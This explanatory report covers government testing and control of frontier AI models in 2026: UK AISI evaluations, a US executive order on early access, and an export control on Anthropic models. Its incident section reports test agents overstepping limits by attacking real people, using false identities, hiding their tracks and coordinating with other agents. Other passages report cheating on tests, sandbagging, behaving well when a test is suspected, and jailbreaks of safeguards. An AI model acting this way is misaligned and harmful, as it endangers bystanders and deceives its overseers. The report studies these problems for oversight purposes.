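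Access varies between models from the same company. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the raw text can show whether a model planned to cheat or cheated without planning to. AISI could read this text for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not have full access to it for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so it left those two out of that part of its analysis. Even full access has limits, because models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

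These agreements also do not oblige a developer to fix what the testers find, or to delay a release because of it. Testing can still lead to fixes, as when OpenAI quickly repaired ChatGPT Agent, so Transformer's conclusion that the American system for vetting models "has little influence over real outcomes" is too strong as a description of every test. But such a repair is easy, and the company would want to make it anyway. If a finding called for months of delay, the institutes could only try to persuade the developer to wait.

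Testers who rely on a company's goodwill also have a reason to be gentle, because the company can respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. AISI's publications don't read as though it has softened its findings. But its access also depends on decisions made elsewhere, including an American request in 2026 to keep models from British testers.

### The test that reached real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent under evaluation had proposed a malicious code change to a real, public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

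The evaluation compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. They also occurred in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

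In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the files. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

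AISI found no resulting harm. A human maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public suspected that a file was malicious and opened it in a secure environment. AISI conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents the internet connection they used, so they never broke out of the test environment. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. These mistakes do not explain every violation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

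The response was fast, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alarm. The alarm came from general network security because nobody was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. AISI had also had a warning. Its article on cheating, published a week before the discovery, describes an earlier test that had been accidentally made impossible to solve, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. After the July incident, AISI admitted that it had not revisited its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

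In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough". AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and monitors watch the runs live. For about two months, a containment failure left Britain without some of the tests it most needed.

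### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulated copies to see how far this belief explained its behaviour. The model again concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but weaker patterns.

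AISI (2026) also told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. A mistaken belief about the setting is therefore a poor explanation for the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may be due to the models behaving better when they recognise a test.

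In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state and counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to affect a real choice. The same measure gave 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

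The problem is worst for tests of whether a model *will* misbehave, because good behavior is weak evidence if the model suspected a test. A model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the setting. But models can also deliberately underperform on capability tests, which is called sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging in exercises where testers had to identify the models that were holding back.

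cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often its model recognises a test but gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes what the model does. Without that estimate a government cannot correct its results for test awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence against a model even when its reasoning says that the situation is simulated. Their rule keeps testers from excusing an attack too easily, but it cannot tell them how much to trust a model that recognises the test and behaves well.

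## The June 2026 US order on early government access to models

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the intelligence agencies a leading part in pre-release testing, which had mainly been CAISI's job. Under the order, a developer whose model is very good at hacking can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets access. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides how good at hacking a model must be for this to apply.

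### From Mythos to a signed order

The order was a change of course for Trump, who had begun his term by ordering an end to Biden's AI rules. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a race, primarily with China, and the White House believed a hands-off policy would best help America win it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but declined to release it to the public, saying its hacking ability made it too dangerous. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a Substack newsletter by binarybreakaway (2026), traces the order to that announcement. The order does not mention Mythos, but the link is plausible because the only ability the order measures is hacking, which Anthropic had warned about.

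On 21 May, the White House abruptly postponed the first planned signing of the order, to which it had invited top AI executives (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Politico published the draft the next day. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed version as nearly identical to that draft.

The main change was to shorten the government's access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the scheme's drafters had to consult. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but the order doesn't mention it.

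The administration had already engaged directly with pre-deployment evaluation through the agreements CAISI signed four weeks before the order, though the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order the administration's first such engagement. The order added a role for the NSA, a stated period of access, and government involvement in choosing who gets a model next.

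### Section 3 clause by clause

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out the scheme in barely two pages. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to build it, with the Department of War acting through the NSA and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

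Clause (a) told officials to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number or compute threshold and does not describe the tests. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to learn the threshold.

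Under the clause, the NSA's director then makes "such a determination". Read strictly, this phrase refers to setting the threshold. But the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model has passed it, and most commentators think the director has both powers. Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others at the Department of War. The Secretary of Commerce, whom the drafters added to the consultation on designing the scheme, is not on this second list.

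Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. Because the threshold is secret, asking may be the only way to find out, but developers do not have to ask.

Second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The framework must include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not specify what level of access the government gets, whether the developer switches off the model's safeguards, or what officials may do with the model. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe the model for offensive and defensive uses.

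Other parts of the order show its defensive purpose more clearly. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators, to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the patches. A month with a strong hacking model would give the clearinghouse many flaws to confirm and patches to coordinate.

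Third, the developer and the government "collaborate" to select the trusted partners who get early access. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for settling disagreements over the choice.

Clause (c) bars reading section 3 as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to force two Anthropic models offline.

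Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 40 days or let its details leak, the developer would need a separate contract or statute to sue, which makes the confidentiality terms in the framework important to developers.

### When the 30 days begin and end

Under clause (b), the window comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be much earlier than the public release. News reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 November, the window comes before 1 October.

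| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Government access can begin under the order |
| 1 October | Trusted partners get the model |
| 16 October | Government access would begin if the 30 days ran to the public release |
| 15 November | The public gets the model |

On this schedule, the government gets access to the model 75 days before the public. On the mistaken reading, the partners would have had it for 15 days before the government did. The difference matters for security because a preview gives more people access to the model, who could misuse it or lose control of their access. It also matters to the developer because officials who find a problem in September can still influence who gets the model in October.

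The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part. The order doesn't address a developer that skips the preview and releases straight to the public, and its wording leaves unclear whether the public release would end the window. Clause (b) also doesn't provide for continued access once the partners have the model, although CISA's separate task of helping agencies obtain covered models might fill that gap.

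### The framework that the White House kept private

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. The official would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

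The next day, the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with company staff. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Google also attended, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the document and would show it only to companies in the process. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

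Campus Technology noted that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, so it is hard to say which of the developers that attended have signed up. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July, before the framework existed, and Forlini reports that officials also worked closely with OpenAI before a July release. In both cases the companies were willing to cooperate, but the terms are unclear. Forlini also found it unclear whether the August text was final, because people at the meeting raised the possibility of a further event.

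高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that advisers told the companies the government would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models (those with downloadable weights). Axios confirms only that participants discussed open models. 高 adds that the White House had put no single official in charge, and that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together.

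The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which outside observers had expected to see. The official who spoke to Axios gave little reason for withholding it, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask what standards it used to assess models. In September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published, as Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

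### The SI Force and its auditor deadline

In the autumn the White House added a separate effort that relies on private auditors. Five days after six companies signed the September accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, on social media. The task force of senior officials coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

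Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the AI task force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries are also members. The task force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The report is therefore due around February 2027. The task force also aims to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

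The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) observed that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have. In mid-October the Force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But a task force that a president sets up cannot fine a company or compel it to report anything unless a statute gives it that power.

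The deadline for hiring external auditors is not binding. On 3 December the Trump AI task force met the six companies that signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that officials and company leaders "agreed" to dates for a "nonbinding" accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance, as Stan reported.

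*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing a date. The auditors also have no date by which they must finish, so a company that signs a contract on 30 December has met the deadline even if the audit starts the following summer. None of the commitments gives officials access to a model.

Individual members of the SI Force have legal powers through their own agencies. Ferguson's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can act against companies that deceive consumers, so in principle it might pursue a signatory that advertised an audit it never commissioned. That would be an ordinary deception case and would move slowly. For now, the SI Force has the president's attention and the companies' promises, and its deadline is best understood as a promise with a date attached.

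### Hacking as the only trigger

A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. Biden's 2023 order was broader. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* complains that, based on what has leaked, the framework misses many of the core concerns about AI safety.

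There is a decent argument for limiting the trigger to hacking. A 30-day head start lets defenders patch software, but it is too short to protect people against a new pathogen. Hacking ability is also easier to measure than biological capability, and the NSA knows the subject well. These are better reasons for starting with hacking than for limiting the scheme to it.

Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend. Early access matters most for these models because nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. Chinese developers would probably not volunteer their models anyway, but Meta and Nvidia, which have both promoted open models, were present on 4 August.

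The timing also leaves out much of a developer's internal use, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. Under clause (b), a developer may approach the government during development, but it need not disclose a model it never plans to share.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that letting the NSA's director both set and apply the standard leaves no outside party with the technical expertise to catch errors. If the benchmark rewards a kind of hacking that matters little in practice, the NSA could designate the wrong models for years and no outsider could show it. The director must consult other officials, but they all serve the same president, so they are a weak substitute for independent review.

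The NSA has another conflict of interest, which the federation does not emphasize. If the agency wants early use of a model, it has some reason to find that the model is covered. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, and a strong hacking model is useful for both. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

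The double role could do less harm than it would under licensing, because designation by itself only leads to a request for access, which the developer can refuse. The harm would grow if other agencies started to treat designation as a sign that a model is dangerous.

The federation proposes two remedies. The first is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These private or university-run bodies work under long-term government contracts that restrict their other work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They also already have cleared staff and secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use.

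This would probably catch technical mistakes. It would do less to address the conflict of interest, because centres that depend on Defense Department funding would be checking one of the department's agencies. The federation concedes that another assessor adds time and cost. Because the window is at most 30 days, the assessor would do best to check the benchmark in advance rather than each model as it arrives.

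The second remedy is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could ask why. Early access to a strong hacking model is valuable, and if the criteria are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a partner got it for its role in defending infrastructure or for its political connections. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was also unclear in August whether foreign governments would qualify. The British government did not respond to Axios' questions, and the EU declined to comment.

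Publishing criteria would reveal little that needs to stay secret, so this is the easier of the two proposals to adopt. It is less certain that NIST would write them independently. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The case for secrecy and consent

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train on published tests. If the threshold were public, developers would know how much hacking ability they could leave in a model without triggering review. The tests may also use software flaws known only to the NSA, and publishing the tests would reveal those flaws to attackers.

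None of this applies to the procedural rules. Foreign spies gain little from knowing how long officials keep a model, who may handle it or what a partner has to prove, and companies need this information to plan. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Small developers have the most practical complaint, since a company that wasn't invited in August has to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to approach the NSA.

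The voluntary form is easier to defend. Trump could set it up in two months without Congress, and without the argument over legal authority that followed Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Officials can change the tests as models improve, whereas a threshold written into a statute might take years to amend. Developers may also talk more freely about a model's flaws when an admission can't trigger a penalty.

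According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could still fail if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. Participation also has drawbacks for developers, who can expect more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results, and a greater risk of leaks.

A voluntary scheme needs developers to trust the government with their most valuable product. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has undermined that trust by gutting agencies, sending contradictory signals on regulation and being open to influence from outside interests. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that developers' consent means much. She called the arrangement a system of "soft compliance"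 in which a developer has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

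## The export control that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, two months before officials finished the framework, the White House spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic refused. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

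### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that filter requests and answers. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

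The US government and AISI both tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, along with private organisations and Anthropic's staff, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. AISI had made some progress towards one in a short testing window. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day and warned that universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent completely, so officials had reason to know that the safeguards were strong but imperfect.

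It is less clear whether the US government approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the 9 June date several times and officials did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the deployment. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. Because testing was voluntary, officials had no formal approval to give.

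On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Nolan notes that it is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative, since one source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

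Accounts of that Friday differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that export controls were a last resort. A source at Anthropic says the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no explanation of what the threat was. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

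The administration had considered using export controls a few weeks earlier, when officials objected to Anthropic giving a South Korean telecommunications company access to an earlier Mythos model. They held off on the controls after Anthropic revoked the access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

### A licence requirement for one company

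The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Normally its Bureau of Industry and Security controls a new technology by writing a rule, often after asking for public comment. With such a letter, the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, and the requirement applies at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

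The letter to Anthropic was far broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report of the letter, adds that the requirement had no end date. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

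Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal provisions he relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second, in the department's regulations, lets it send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

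The letter did not stop Americans from using the models. But a "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered a German engineer working in San Francisco, even if she worked for Anthropic.

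Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people register for a cloud model with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, but users can disguise it, and it doesn't show their nationality. Because the order took effect immediately, the only safe way to comply was to cut everyone off. With months to prepare, Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports, though an American customer could still have forwarded the model's answers to a foreigner.

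Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted the model taken offline for everyone and knew the order would have that effect. The events of that Friday support the first claim, because officials had been asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, not to keep foreigners from using it.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

An export control can only restrict exports, and it is doubtful that typing a question into Fable 5 and reading the answer involves an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

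Weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But customers never receive Fable 5's weights, which stay on the servers that run it. A control on the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

The department's own past practice weighs against applying export controls to ordinary customers, who only have access to the models. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as the provider did not hand over the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security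 Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

The department's best counterargument is probably distillation, because a foreign laboratory can acquire some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, without seeing its weights. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat sharing object code as releasing the source. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may well be more practical than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it would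 justify limits on heavy use better than a ban on asking even one.

The third theory is that some individual answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and detailed help with a cyberweapon might qualify. But Lutnick's letter controlled two models by name and did not identify the items that their answers would help someone build. Most requests from Fable 5's customers also had nothing to do with weapons.

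The letter's worldwide scope is another difficulty, because the military-intelligence provision covers only specified countries and the letter applied equally to users such as a hospital in Leeds. The Harvard essay considers it plausible that Anthropic could also have relied on an exemption for software that its maker has already distributed widely.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern dual-use capabilities (those with both civilian and military uses) such as frontier models. On this view, officials who fear that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities should stop the exports first and settle the technical argument later. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but it doesn't show that answering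 a prompt is an export, which is what the department most needed to establish.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. A week later the department withdrew the control, leaving much less of the order for the judge to vacate. The department did not give up any part of its legal basis, which was plausible for model weights but weak for ordinary use of the models.

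### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no evidence for it. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

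Anthropic described the same finding as minor. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried at least eight models on the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write it.

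If that is right, the control did little to keep these particular abilities from Chinese military intelligence, which could get them from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself but had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

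The comparison doesn't fully answer the government's concern, though. It shows only that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were easy to find, and the same technique might have worked on harder ones. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at hacking than almost any human expert, so a gap in the safeguards could in principle give users access to abilities that the weaker models lack. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no such abilities and that it had other defences in case the classifiers failed, including monitoring and storing customers' prompts for 30 days. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument, because the government never published an example of harmful output that only Fable 5 could produce.

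Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with Amazon's report. One told Axios that models at Mythos's level had to go through the administration so it could harden the government's own national security systems. That would be a reason to delay even a model with flawless safeguards. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

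A separate claim, that Mythos had broken into the NSA's classified systems, also circulated that month. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces it to second-hand remarks about an internal exercise in which the NSA reportedly tested its own defences. A journalist who had helped spread the claim regretted leaving out the caveats.

Many people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Hegseth celebrated the export control by recalling that decision. Sacks denied any connection. The department lifted the control quickly, which is some evidence against a plan to cripple the company, but the lack of published evidence makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

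In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after the shutdown, but it is still awkward for the department, which had just forced the model off the market because of its safeguards.

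### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, including at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, restored some access to Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter covered more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. These institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

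| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Off for all customers | Approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US institutions, with talks on adding others |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense for an export control, because officials could check a list of a hundred institutions but not hundreds of millions of people. Restoring access this way also gave the government a say over who used Mythos 5, even after the control ended. On 30 June, with the licence requirement gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about when its other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad, could regain access.

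Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, dated 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the letter as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm adds that the commitments' detailed terms remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

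Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises the same day. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give selected government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the fixes, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It also promised to provide computing power for government testing and research, and to help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

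Much of this extends what Anthropic was already doing under its agreement with CAISI. The main difference is that the government can now respond to a broken promise by reimposing the licence requirement. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also had reason to cooperate because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off.

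As the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the new safeguards alongside the old ones. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to new ones or close variants. The new classifier also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

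### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer or government should act. Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for years to rate the severity of flaws. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for hacking-related AI jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

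A jailbreak gets a score on each of four measures:

- Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
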